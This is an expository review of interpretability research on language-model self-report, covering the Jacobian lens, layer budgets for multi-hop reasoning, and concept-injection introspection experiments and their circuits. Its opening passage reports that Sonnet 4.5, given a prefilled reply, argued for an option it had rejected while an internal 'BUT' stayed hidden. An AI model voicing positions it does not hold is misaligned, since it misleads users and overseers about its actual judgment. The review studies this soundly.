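A model may not express a state even when it is in the right format. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, and then started its reply for it with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, much more than in the same model before its training as an assistant. Yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given, and it almost never objected. This shows that a state can be in the J-space, with layers still to come, and not appear in the output.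 It is not a failed self-report, because nobody asked the model whether it disagreed.

### Open models and the limits of the lens

Anthropic's researchers confirmed their main results on other Claude models, whose weights are not public. A set of expert commentaries on the work, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on an open model. Nanda leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, located a middle workspace band separately in each of five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. This is sensible because there is no reason to expect the boundaries of 38 and 92 to hold in every model. The layer numbers for the 60-layer model are therefore only an illustration.

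*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports a less favourable result. The Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. This comparison does not test the main purpose of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues had already found it the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token, and they valued it for revealing concepts that are not about to appear in the output.

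The post also tested tokens up to five positions ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have had an advantage, but it did worse there too. The first tests used a lens averaged over only 30 texts, but repeating the next-token test with 150 made little difference. These results leave real doubt about how well the lens works in small models. The post did not test unspoken concepts or locate the bands, so it does not settle whether GPT-2 has a workspace band.

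Even in large models, the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. Gong and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a description of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should infer "black hole" before it answers "event horizon", but at layer 24 the lens showed only "black", in eighth place. Their method uses such fragments to propose complete phrases and checks each phrase against the original activation. Over 2,400 prompts per model, it placed the right concept in the top ten 36.6 percent of the time when it started from the Jacobian lens. A method by Gurnee and colleagues that requires a list of phrases in advance did so 21.7 percent of the time.

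The missing phrases affect the split between the J-space and the remainder. If the network represents "black hole" along a direction of its own, the lens would count much of that direction as remainder even if the model could easily report it. The J-space would then underestimate what the model can report, and a state outside it may still be in a usable format.

The depth of the bands is uncertain for other reasons. The average Jacobian summarises everything between a layer and the output, which is harder for earlier layers. Early layers might therefore hold reportable content in a form that this average cannot capture, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that they set the upper boundary after looking at the results, without a principled definition of where the workspace ends and the motor band begins. Some lens predictions of the next token already appear in the workspace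 band.

Finally, the lens treats a state as an unordered collection of concepts. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. Similarly, finding "sea" at layer 40 would not show whether the network represents the sea as part of the user's text, as a word it might say, or as an unexpected thought of its own. The later layers would still have to determine which it is for the network to answer "yes" to the user's question.

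## How many layers a further step of computation takes

Working out whether "sea" belongs to the user's text or is an unexpected thought is a further step of computation, and it uses up layers. For a report within one forward pass, the requirement is

s + r ≤ e

where s is the layer at which the state becomes usable, r is the number of layers the network needs to turn it into an answer, and e is the last layer at which that answer can still change. If the representation of the sea becomes usable at layer 40 and processing it takes 10 layers, the result is in the residual stream after layer 50. That is early enough if e is 55, but too late if e is 48. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a report, because training may still favour a different answer.

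s can be higher than the layer at which a probe first detects the state. As for e, every layer adds to the vector that the unembedding reads, so strictly speaking the answer can change until the last layer. But if the top layers mainly amplify whichever answer is ahead, the state has to affect the scores before those layers run. In the 60-layer model, the late phase that Lombardo and colleagues describe would begin at about layer 48, and the workspace band would end at about layer 55. A realistic e could therefore be anywhere from 48 to 60.

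The term r is the hardest to estimate because no operation takes a fixed number of layers. The number depends on the network's circuits, which are groups of attention heads and MLP neurons that carry out particular operations. Training determines which circuits a network has, how many layers each one spans and where it sits. One network might have memorised that twice 21 is 42 and need a single MLP to recall it, while another computes the digits separately and combines them several layers later. A circuit's position matters as much as its length. If the only circuit for doubling occupies layers 43 to 47, the network cannot double a number that becomes usable at layer 50, even though ten layers remain.

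*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) gives an example of such circuits forming. Its models learned to answer questions that chain up to four facts without writing out the steps, but only with a great deal of training data. The models looked up each intermediate entity in a later layer than the last, so each additional fact required more layers.

### Estimates from ordinary reasoning

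To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. Questions that need two such steps are called two-hop questions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that swapping "spider" for "ant" in the coordinates of the Jacobian lens changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 70 percent of the time.

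The exchange might have worked only because the lens vector for "spider" already contained a little of "8". If so, exchanging the answers directly should have taken effect at the same depth as exchanging the intermediate concept. When the researchers tested this, exchanging the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth, or about 10 layers in a 60-layer model.

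A calculation with two intermediate results shows the timing in more detail. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5, another Claude model, the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. On their layer scale from 0 to 100, 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking at around layer 71, 42 about eight points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

They confirmed this order with an intervention that does not use the lens. They averaged the residual stream over many prompts in which an intermediate result had some other value, subtracted the average for its true value, and added the difference at a single layer. Changing the 21 in this way flipped the answer at around layer 71, but not at earlier or later layers. Changing the 42 worked at around layer 79, and changing the 49 only in the last few layers. By layer 79, changing the first result no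 longer flipped the answer, presumably because the network had already used the old value. A step can therefore need its input well before the last layer.

Eight points of depth correspond to about 5 layers out of 60. If a state becomes usable at layer 40, the two estimates give the following finishing points:

| Estimated cost of a step | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
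| 5 layers (from 21 to 42) | Layer 45 | Layer 50 | Layer 55 |
| 10 layers (from "spider" to "8") | Layer 50 | Layer 60 | Layer 70 |

If e is 55, the model has room for three steps at the lower number of layers per step, or one at the higher number. If e is 48, it has room for one step at the lower number and none at the higher. If a report took a single 10-layer step and e were 55, the state would have to be usable by layer 45, three quarters of the way through the model.

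These figures are rough. The sampled layers were about four points apart, so the true gap between 21 and 42 could be 4 to 12 points, or two to seven layers out of 60. The last addition also seems to have taken more layers than the doubling, although some of those layers may have been used to prepare the output.

The same sum also shows how r depends on what a network has learned. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers found a representation of "doubled", which suggests that the model had combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation before applying it. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. A network can combine the sign and the 2 while it is still working out 21, so combining them need not lengthen the chain of steps. A network that processed the sign and the 2 only after finding 21 would need more layers for the same sum.

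### When the first step finishes too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked why models fail two-hop questions even when they have learned both facts. One example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to find the performer, John Lennon, before it can find his spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the unstated link between the two facts.

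They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database, and tested six Llama and Pythia models. If a model still gave the right answer when the song or the word "performer" was missing, they dropped the question, because the model could have been using a shortcut. To find when each step finished, they copied the residual stream from one layer into a separate prompt that invites the model to describe an entity. They recorded the first layer at which copying from the end of "the performer of Imagine" made the model name the bridge entity, and the first at which copying from the last token of the question made it name the answer.

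| Model | Total layers | Bridge appears, question answered correctly | Bridge appears, question answered wrongly | Answer appears, question answered correctly | Gap between bridge and answer when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 23% of depth |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 14% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 5% |
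| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 27% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 24% |

The gaps range from 5 to 27 percent of depth, compared with 17 percent in Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is loose because the averages include only cases where the decoding worked, and because the gap includes the layers in which attention moves information about Lennon to the last token. A report produced at the position where the state forms would not need that transfer.

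In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later when the model went on to answer wrongly. In the other two it appeared slightly earlier, so these averages alone are weak evidence that lateness caused the errors. Biran and colleagues suggest that the layers remaining after the bridge entity forms may lack the knowledge needed for the second fact, such as the name of Lennon's wife.

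A method called back-patching tests this. It records the vector at one layer, runs the same question again, and inserts the vector at a lower layer in the same position, so that the layers in between can process it again. For 32 to 66 percent of the questions that a model had failed, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. In those cases the vector from the higher layer contained enough information for a correct answer, and the network had layers that could use it.

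The success rates rest on a lenient criterion, because a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs of layers and success with any one of them was enough. Back-patching also both gives the network more layers to run and sends the vector through different ones, so we can't tell from the results whether the model had too few layers left or the wrong ones.

Later work has found similar delays. *Back Attention* (2025) reports that, when a model recalls a single fact, layers 7 to 20 supply features of the entity, and layers 20 to 31 hold the knowledge that maps those features and the relation (such as "spouse") to the answer. In failed two-hop questions, the features of the bridge entity did not arrive until layer 28, so they could activate the knowledge for the second step only in layers 28 to 31. The model then tended to answer with the bridge entity, which would be "John Lennon" in the question about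 his wife. The paper describes its results as only partly consistent with the "hopping too late" explanation.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) studies models that attach an image encoder to a language model. In three of them, probes could identify the pictured entity well only from the middle-to-late layers. Such a model may fail a question about a pictured landmark even though its language model can answer when the text names the landmark.

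### The layers that can read a state

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) varied the layer at which the bridge entity became available by inserting a model's own representation of the right entity at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of" a named person. Inserting it at layers 2 to 10 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, or layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B, raised accuracy on the second step from 3–6 percent to 20–26 percent. Naming the entity in the question gave 22 to 34 percent, so these insertions recovered most of the possible gain.

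Inserting the entity in late layers did not help. If only the number of remaining layers mattered, an insertion somewhat past the middle should have worked, since a step that takes 17 percent of the depth needs only about five of the 28 layers. The layers that read the bridge entity apparently start earlier. The reading also continues through many layers, since blocking attention to the bridge left the answers largely intact only when the block began at layer 24. For self-report, then, r can understate the problem, because a state could form with ten layers remaining and still be too late for the layers that would have processed it.

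Training can make a state available early enough for later layers to use, but it does not always do so. Shi fine-tuned models on invented changes to facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models stated the new fact correctly 97 to 100 percent of the time, but correctly answered only about 30 percent of questions that needed it as an intermediate step, such as who is head of state of that person's country. Fine-tuning had taught the models to name the new country, but the layers that carry out the next step still mostly received the old one.

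Shi then added a training objective that pulls the vector at the end of the description towards the model's own representation of the new country. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the two-hop questions rose to 71 percent, compared with 54 percent for chains of facts the model had already learned. A model that outputs the right word about its own state may likewise be unable to use that state in a further step. Changing where and in what form the state appears would fix this without extra layers.

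### Answers that appear before the intermediate step

All these estimates assume that the network completes the steps in order, as some trained models apparently do. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies layer 5 as the transition between the two steps in the model it analyses, because the probability of the final answer starts to rise after that layer.

Liu, Liu and colleagues found in *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) that this order can reverse in longer chains. They used the same decoding method as Biran and colleagues on questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. They found no reversal on two-hop questions. On four-hop questions, however, they could decode Llama 3's final answer at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity at the subject's last token only from layer 5.6.

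Liu and colleagues propose that MLPs in the lower layers recall many related facts at once, at several token positions, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. Given a question about the head of state of an author's native country, the MLPs might recall several heads of state before the network has identified the country. The number of layers between the points where two entities become decodable would then be a poor measure of how many layers a step takes. Back-patching might also work for a different reason, by giving the network a second chance to recall and select facts.

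Decoding from the lowest layers is noisy, and an answer that can be decoded is not necessarily the one the network has selected. The timings from Claude models are harder to explain by these problems, because changing the intermediate result in those models changed the answer. A possible shortcut still matters for self-report, because a model could reach "no" in its early layers by association with how AI systems usually answer such questions, without any step that involves its actual state.

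### Evidence against steps in the upper half

Opus 4.5 did both the doubling and the final addition in the top third of the network. Csordás and colleagues looked for this kind of stepwise computation in Llama and Qwen models and found almost none in the upper half. Their finding, which rests on several different measurements, is the strongest evidence against the estimates above.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The direction of the contributions changed at the same depth. In much of the lower half, they tended to cancel what was already in the stream, while in the upper half they tended to strengthen it.

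In the layer-skipping experiment described earlier, they measured the change in each later layer's contribution as follows:

change = ‖Δ − Δ'‖ / ‖Δ‖

Here Δ is what the later layer normally adds, and Δ' is what it adds after the skip. A value of 0 means the later layer adds exactly what it did before, and a value of 1 means the change is as large as the original contribution. The value stayed low when the researchers skipped a layer in the upper half. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect only at later ones, layers in the upper half had almost no influence, apart from a few at the very top. The upper half therefore seemed to produce few intermediate results that other computations used.

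Another intervention, residual erasure, replaces the vector at one token and one layer with an uninformative average. If the answer changes, the network still needed information from that token at that depth. In an arithmetic problem with several operations, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network. If the network had to finish the earlier operations before using the numbers for the later ones, those numbers should have stayed important in higher layers. Integrated gradients, which estimate each token's influence from the slopes of the output, gave similar results. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but they too showed no sign of useful computation in the upper half.

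To compare easy and hard problems, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score:

d = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

where l is a layer's number and e(l) is its measured importance for later tokens. If only layers 20 and 60 mattered, and mattered equally, the score would be 40. If layer 60 became three times as important as layer 20, the score would rise to 50. Harder problems should therefore raise the score if they draw on higher layers. It stayed about the same across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and across different numbers of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain facts. The researchers used 20 examples at each level.

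Finally, they trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the much shallower 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. If so, r is closer to a fixed share of a network's depth than to a fixed number of layers, and a deeper model would not automatically have room for more steps. This result comes from a single pair of models, but *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found that the share of layers doing substantial work was stable across model sizes. That share was also largely the same for everyday scenes, school maths and competition problems.

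### Why the results may differ

The depth score is based on effects at later tokens. In the arithmetic experiment, though, Opus 4.5 worked out 21, 42 and 49 at the last token of the prompt and used the result directly to predict the next word. A chain of steps like that would hardly affect the score. Residual erasure applied to the numbers in a sum could also miss such steps, because the model could gather all the numbers at the last token by the middle of the network and then work through the operations there one by one.

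The skipping experiment is harder to discount, because one version of it included the current token. But the experiment measures the total size of a change, and a small change can alter the answer. In Sonnet 4.5, the reportable part of the residual stream explained at most 10 percent of its variance beyond chance. If the same is true of other models, replacing 21 with another number might change the answer while barely altering the size of later contributions. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has run both kinds of test on the same model and the same sum.

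Csordás and colleagues also mostly studied a model older than Opus 4.5, Llama 3.1 70B, and found an exception within their own sample, Qwen 3 32B. Its lower layers seemed to work independently, and the model began to combine information from earlier tokens only at around layer 40. It appeared to use all of its layers. Training also made a difference. Small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later operations, while fine-tuning an existing Llama model had only a marginal effect.

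The arithmetic result describes only one expression in detail, and the two-hop estimate comes from only 50 prompts. They show that some models can build on intermediate results in late layers, but not how often models do so in ordinary text. Most tokens probably don't need such a chain of steps, so averages over many tokens would look much like what Csordás and colleagues found.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that avoids some of these problems. The model reads a short family story and has to complete the last sentence with a single token. In one story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, so the missing word for Elizabeth's relation to Michael is "daughter". Each story chains together between 2 and 10 relations, which allows precise control over the number of steps.

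In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers to short chains began to appear several layers earlier than answers to long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Copying vectors between versions of a story also showed that models generally used more layers to combine the information in longer chains. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that pretrained models adjust their use of depth to the task. The pattern was clearer after fine-tuning on the stories, especially when the training did not try to preserve the model's general language ability.

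If the model works as Llama 3.1 70B appears to, the state that forms at layer 40 of 60 could still raise the score of "yes" directly, but later layers would make little use of any intermediate result. The model might then react to the presence of the sea without being able to compare it with the conversation about tax. If it works more like Opus 4.5, it could have enough layers left for that comparison and perhaps one or two further steps, provided training has produced the circuits for them in those layers.

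## The layers between an injected concept and a report of it

Arithmetic and two-hop questions give only indirect estimates of how many layers a model needs to notice one of its own states. Concept injection tests this more directly, because the researcher chooses the layer where the state appears.

### Twenty layers are sometimes enough

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words from the prompt "Tell me about [word]", much as Gurnee and colleagues later did. He then added each vector v at the same layer while the model worked on a different text:

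h_new = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the injection. The new text told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Another model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept.

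At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions it normally answered "no", so the vectors do not push it towards "yes" in general.

Injection worked best about two thirds of the way up the model. In the imagined 60-layer model this would be layer 40, where the representation of the sea forms. About 20 layers can therefore be enough for a model to notice a state and name it, although Opus 4.1 failed in most trials even with injection at the best layer. Lack of depth probably does not explain all of these failures, because the model missed some concepts at injection strengths that were enough for it to notice others.

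When Lindsey injected concepts in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injection, or noticed the injection only after mentioning the concept. In one trial, where the concept was "amphitheaters", the model first denied detecting a thought, then accidentally used the word while describing its state, and only then reported an injection. The few remaining layers were enough to get the word into the reply, but apparently too few for the model to detect it. Once the word was in the text, the model could detect it in a new forward pass, starting from the first layer. The later report may therefore depend on the model's earlier output, so it is not clear evidence of self-report in the sense used here.

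Lindsey injected each vector into the layer it came from, so changing the layer changed both the vector and the number of layers left after it. The peak at two thirds may therefore occur partly because that layer represents concepts particularly clearly.

### How an injection removes a default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (ICML 2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues traced the layers involved in reporting an injected concept in Gemma 3 27B, the 62-layer model in which Kumaran and colleagues studied confidence. They number the layers from 0 to 61 and mostly injected concepts at layer 37. Injecting there left 24 layers above and gave the highest rate of the model both noticing the injection and naming the concept.

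They used a prompt much like Lindsey's and ran 100 trials for each of 500 concepts. On average, the model reported an injected thought in 38 percent of trials, but the rate varied widely by concept, from 0 percent for "silk" to 100 percent for "garlic". It gave no false alarms on the trial numbers used in the experiment, 1 to 10. With some higher numbers, it reported thoughts that nobody had injected, and with "Trial 30" it reliably reported one about apples.

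To find out which layers mattered, the researchers replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average output from runs without an injection. Unlike zero ablation, this keeps the MLP's usual contribution and removes only its response to the injection. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0 to 24.2 percent. It was also the only MLP whose output significantly raised detection when the researchers copied it from an injected run into a normal one. Replacing any single layer's attention output with its average made little difference.

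Layer 45 thus accounts for a little over a third of the detections, and the rest do not depend on its MLP. To see what this MLP and others contribute, Macar and colleagues used transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that approximates an MLP with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers scored each feature by its direct effect on the answer:

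push towards "yes" = activation × w · (u_yes − u_no)

where w is the vector the feature adds to the stream, and u_yes and u_no are the directions from which the unembedding computes the scores of the two words. They selected the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "no" and called them gates. These gates are in layers 45 to 61. Many are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger.

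When the researchers kept the injection but returned the gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. The 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "yes" had no measurable effect. The injection therefore seems to work mainly by removing support for "no". Suppose the gates normally give "no" a score of 4, while "yes" has a score of 2. The probability of "yes" is then 12 percent. If an injection reduces the gates' contribution to 1, the probability of "yes" rises to 73 percent, although its score is still 2.

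Other features, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, make the gates less active. These carriers are most common in layer 38, immediately above the injection. Some respond to particular concepts, such as features for geological terms that respond to "granite", and others are more general. When the researchers removed the carriers' response to an injection, the activity of the strongest gate roughly doubled. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each has only a small effect. Returning 441,000 of them to their normal activity cut the detection rate from 38.6 to 13.8 percent.

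### Why noticing takes more than one step

A typical gate becomes less active whether the researchers add a vector or subtract it. A single MLP feature cannot produce this pattern from the injected vector, because its activity can only rise or only fall as the stream moves in one direction. Two steps can do it. In a simplified version, x is the strength of the injection along one direction, and it can be positive or negative:

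carrier A = max(0, x)

carrier B = max(0, −x)

gate = max(0, 4 − carrier A − carrier B)

Without an injection, x is 0 and the gate's activity is 4. At x = 3, carrier A is 3 and the gate falls to 1. At x = −3, carrier B is 3 and the gate again falls to 1. The gate takes the carriers' results as input, so it has to be in a higher layer. Detecting an injection this way therefore takes at least two layers, and the actual circuit is spread over more.

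The residual stream at layer 45 also seems to contain information that the injected vectors lack. The researchers took the average difference between concepts that the model usually detected and those it usually missed, and used it to steer the model on ordinary prompts. When they computed this difference from the injected vectors at layer 37, the model's replies became more assertive but didn't express more surprise. When they computed it from the activations at layer 45, the replies also expressed more surprise. By layer 45, the network may have computed that the concept was out of place.

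The circuit stays in the same place when the injection layer changes. When Macar and colleagues injected at layer 29 instead of layer 37, the MLP in layer 45 was still the most important one, even though it was now 16 layers after the injection instead of eight. A state that appeared at layer 50 would be too late to affect this MLP and could affect only the gates above it. This fits the idea that a circuit's position can matter as much as the number of layers left.

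Naturally formed states can arise early enough to reach the gates. In the same model, steering confidence at the last token before the rating worked best at layers 30 to 35, at least ten layers before layer 45. But the gates respond to an artificial vector that doesn't fit the context, and nobody has shown that they respond to confidence.

### Noticing needs more depth than naming

The peak at layer 37 combines different results for detection and identification. Detection was highest when Macar and colleagues injected the concept in the middle layers. To measure identification separately, they started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and let the model fill in the concept. This forced identification became more accurate as they injected the concept closer to the final layer.

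Forced identification needs little computation. The vector for "bread" comes from a model that is about to talk about bread, so adding it in a late layer can raise the score of "bread" almost directly. Detecting the injection also requires the carriers and gates to respond, so it appears to need more remaining layers than identifying the concept does. The gates also matter less for identification, since returning them to normal reduced forced identification only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent.

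For recalled facts, choosing between options such as "yes" and "no" seemed to need fewer layers than producing a content word. The reverse holds for an injected concept, because the vector already makes the word more likely and the model skips most of the processing needed to produce it. A representation of the sea that forms naturally might not promote the word "sea" as directly, so the model could need more layers to name it.

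The drop in detection at late layers also may not come entirely from having too few layers left. Each layer had its own vectors, and those from late layers may be worse at activating the carriers.

### Finding the injected token

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a task that can be scored without a judge. The prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model has to answer with the label of the affected word or with "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model cannot get clues from its own reply.

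The researchers tested three models: Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the models found the right word in 54, 44 and 66 percent of injected trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten positions. Without an injection, they correctly answered "none" in 89, 63 and 88 percent of trials. The researchers had screened most of each model's English vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that worked best, so these scores don't represent concepts in general.

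Two groups of attention heads influenced the models' reports. The researchers searched the middle layers for the sets of 32 heads that most influenced whether a model reported an injection at all, and called them gate heads. They then replaced these heads' outputs at the last prompt token, where the model computes its answer. Giving the heads their normal outputs during an injected run raised the share of "none" answers from 38 to 82 percent in Qwen, from 25 to 61 percent in Llama and from 24 to 81 percent in Gemma. Giving them their injected-run outputs during a normal run made the models report injections that had not taken place.

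One or two heads in a slightly later layer, called router heads, help select the position. Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one word but made the router heads attend to the token after a different word. The three models then named that other word in 63, 70 and 36 percent of trials, and the word where the concept was injected in 2, 4 and 28 percent. In Gemma, the position evidently also reaches the answer by other routes.

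The router heads cannot produce a report on their own. When the gate heads had their normal outputs, the models mostly answered "none", even if the router heads had their outputs from an injected run. Whether something had happened also became visible before its position did. In the middle layers, the vectors at the last prompt token already differed between trials in which the model would name a word and trials in which it would answer "none", but the ten positions formed clear clusters only after the router heads had run.

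### How many layers the circuits use

Both studies number layers from zero, so the last layer of a 36-layer model is layer 35. The table uses layer 45 as the end point for Gemma 3 27B because that layer's MLP had the largest effect. For the other three models, it uses the router heads.

| Model | Study | Total layers | Injection layer | Layers containing the gates | End point | Layers from injection to end point | Layers left above it |
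|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 62 | 37 | 45–61 | 45 | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | Zou and colleagues | 36 | 3 | 17–23 | 24 | 21 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zou and colleagues | 32 | 0 | 13–16 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Zou and colleagues | 48 | 0 | 21–28 | 29 | 29 | 18 |

For the last three models, the gate column gives the range of layers that Zou and colleagues searched. A wider search in Gemma 3 12B still found most of the heads in nearly the same layers.

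The smaller models may not have needed all 17 to 29 layers. Zou and colleagues tried every layer and chose the one where the model located the injection most accurately, which was at or near the bottom. The signal then had to pass through all the layers between there and the heads in the middle of the network, whether or not it needed them. Gemma 3 27B gives a tighter estimate of how many layers are needed, because an injection at layer 37 changed the gates in layer 45, eight layers later.

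In the depth condition, a report would require about 8 layers if the gates in layer 45 were enough, and up to 24 if the model also needed the gates near the top. If a state becomes usable at layer 40 of 60, adding 8 layers gives layer 48, which is just early enough under the strictest estimate of when an answer can still change.

But the end points all lie between 56 and 74 percent of the way through the model. In a 60-layer model, they would be at about layers 34 to 45. If the model resembled Llama 3.1 8B, a state formed at layer 40 would come after the router heads had run. If it resembled Gemma 3 27B, the state would have only four or five layers to affect the most important gates. But in Opus 4.1, injecting at about this depth worked best. A state that forms with 20 layers remaining may thus be early enough in one model and too late for the relevant circuit in another.

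The studies also disagree about which parts of a layer matter. Macar and colleagues found no critical attention heads, whereas Zou and colleagues found several but did not examine how MLPs process the signal. Their different tasks may explain the disagreement. When the vector is injected only at a single earlier word, attention has to bring the information to the last token, but if the last token also receives the vector, its MLPs can respond without that transfer.

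### Noticing a state or noticing something odd

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that these experiments may show only a general sensitivity to anything unusual. In Lindsey's design, the network's state is unusual in every trial with an altered activation, so a model that detects only that its state is unusual would still give the right answers.

Singh and colleagues added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these prompts as injections. When the researchers added a third choice, manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues traced their circuit,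 also failed to distinguish injection from manipulation through the text.

Singh and colleagues point out that success at detecting injections would not establish that a model introspects either. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length could detect many injections reliably. It would respond to a property of its state without representing that it was in that state. The researchers do not conclude from this that models lack introspection.

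Zou and colleagues reply with two control experiments. In the first, they injected random vectors of the same length as their concept vectors, and the models found the affected word in only 0.8, 6.7 and 0 percent of trials. The models reported injections no more often than when nothing had changed, so a large disturbance is not enough to make them report one. In the second, they replaced one of the ten words in the text with the concept's name or a random word. The models picked out the replaced word in 1 to 11 percent of trials, depending on the model and labels.

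The comparison with random vectors is uneven because the researchers had selected concepts that had already worked, and had chosen the layer and strength to suit concepts rather than random vectors. Random vectors can also trigger detection in other models. When Lindsey injected very long random vectors into Opus 4.1, it reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials. An odd word in a list is also a much weaker manipulation than an instruction to be obsessed with something. The controls rule out a detector that responds only to size, but not one that responds to many kinds of unusual content.

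Differences between concepts are also evidence against size as the explanation. Concepts that the models located well changed the keys read by the gate heads only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as concepts they located badly, but the heads' queries picked up those changes 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. Whether an injection leads to a report therefore depends partly on whether its direction matches what the heads read.

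Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B detects easily and subtracted each concept's vector from the other's. In 23 percent of the pairs, both differences led the model to report an injection. These differences are opposite vectors, so they could not both lead to detection if one direction in the stream controlled the answer. A simple push towards "yes" therefore doesn't explain these results either.

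Zou and colleagues also question whether anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. In their view, a model has introspective access if its report depends on an internal change through an internal route and does more than translate that change directly into words. Anomaly detection also counts as self-report under the definition used here, because a different state would lead to a different answer. But the ability is narrow. It could help a model notice that the concept of the sea is out of place in a conversation about tax, but not report its confidence, because confidence is a normal part of answering a question.

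### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) raise a different objection in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and argue that the models detect that something unusual happened but not what it was.

One of the researchers' main arguments rests on the model's wrong guesses. In 4,733 cases, Qwen detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, and 74.8 percent of the time that concept was "apple". The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words. If the model had partial access to the content, they should tend to resemble the injected concept. The wrong guesses also came early, about 12 words into the reply. When the researchers injected at layer 35, the right concept appeared only after about 43 words on average.

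In another experiment, the injection stopped at the end of the user's message. Qwen still detected the injection about as often, but named the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was at layer 50 or above. This suggests that continuing the injection during the reply had directly made Qwen more likely to write the concept's name. If so, correct naming in such experiments would be weak evidence of self-report, much like the forced identification in Gemma 3 27B.

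The results across layers support the difference in depth between detecting an injection and naming its concept. Qwen detected injections most often at layer 30, in 53.9 percent of its usable replies, but named the right concept most often at layer 70, in 13.9 percent. In Llama, however, both rates were highest at layer 30.

Some of the detections are also doubtful. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" as often when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether another model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. They therefore concentrated on layers 20 to 35, where it mostly answered "yes" about itself. Even in that range, a high-strength injection at layer 30 led Qwen to claim in 29 percent of replies that it felt as though it had hands. Its detection rate was higher than 29 percent, but some of the detections may come from the same tendency to accept strange suggestions.

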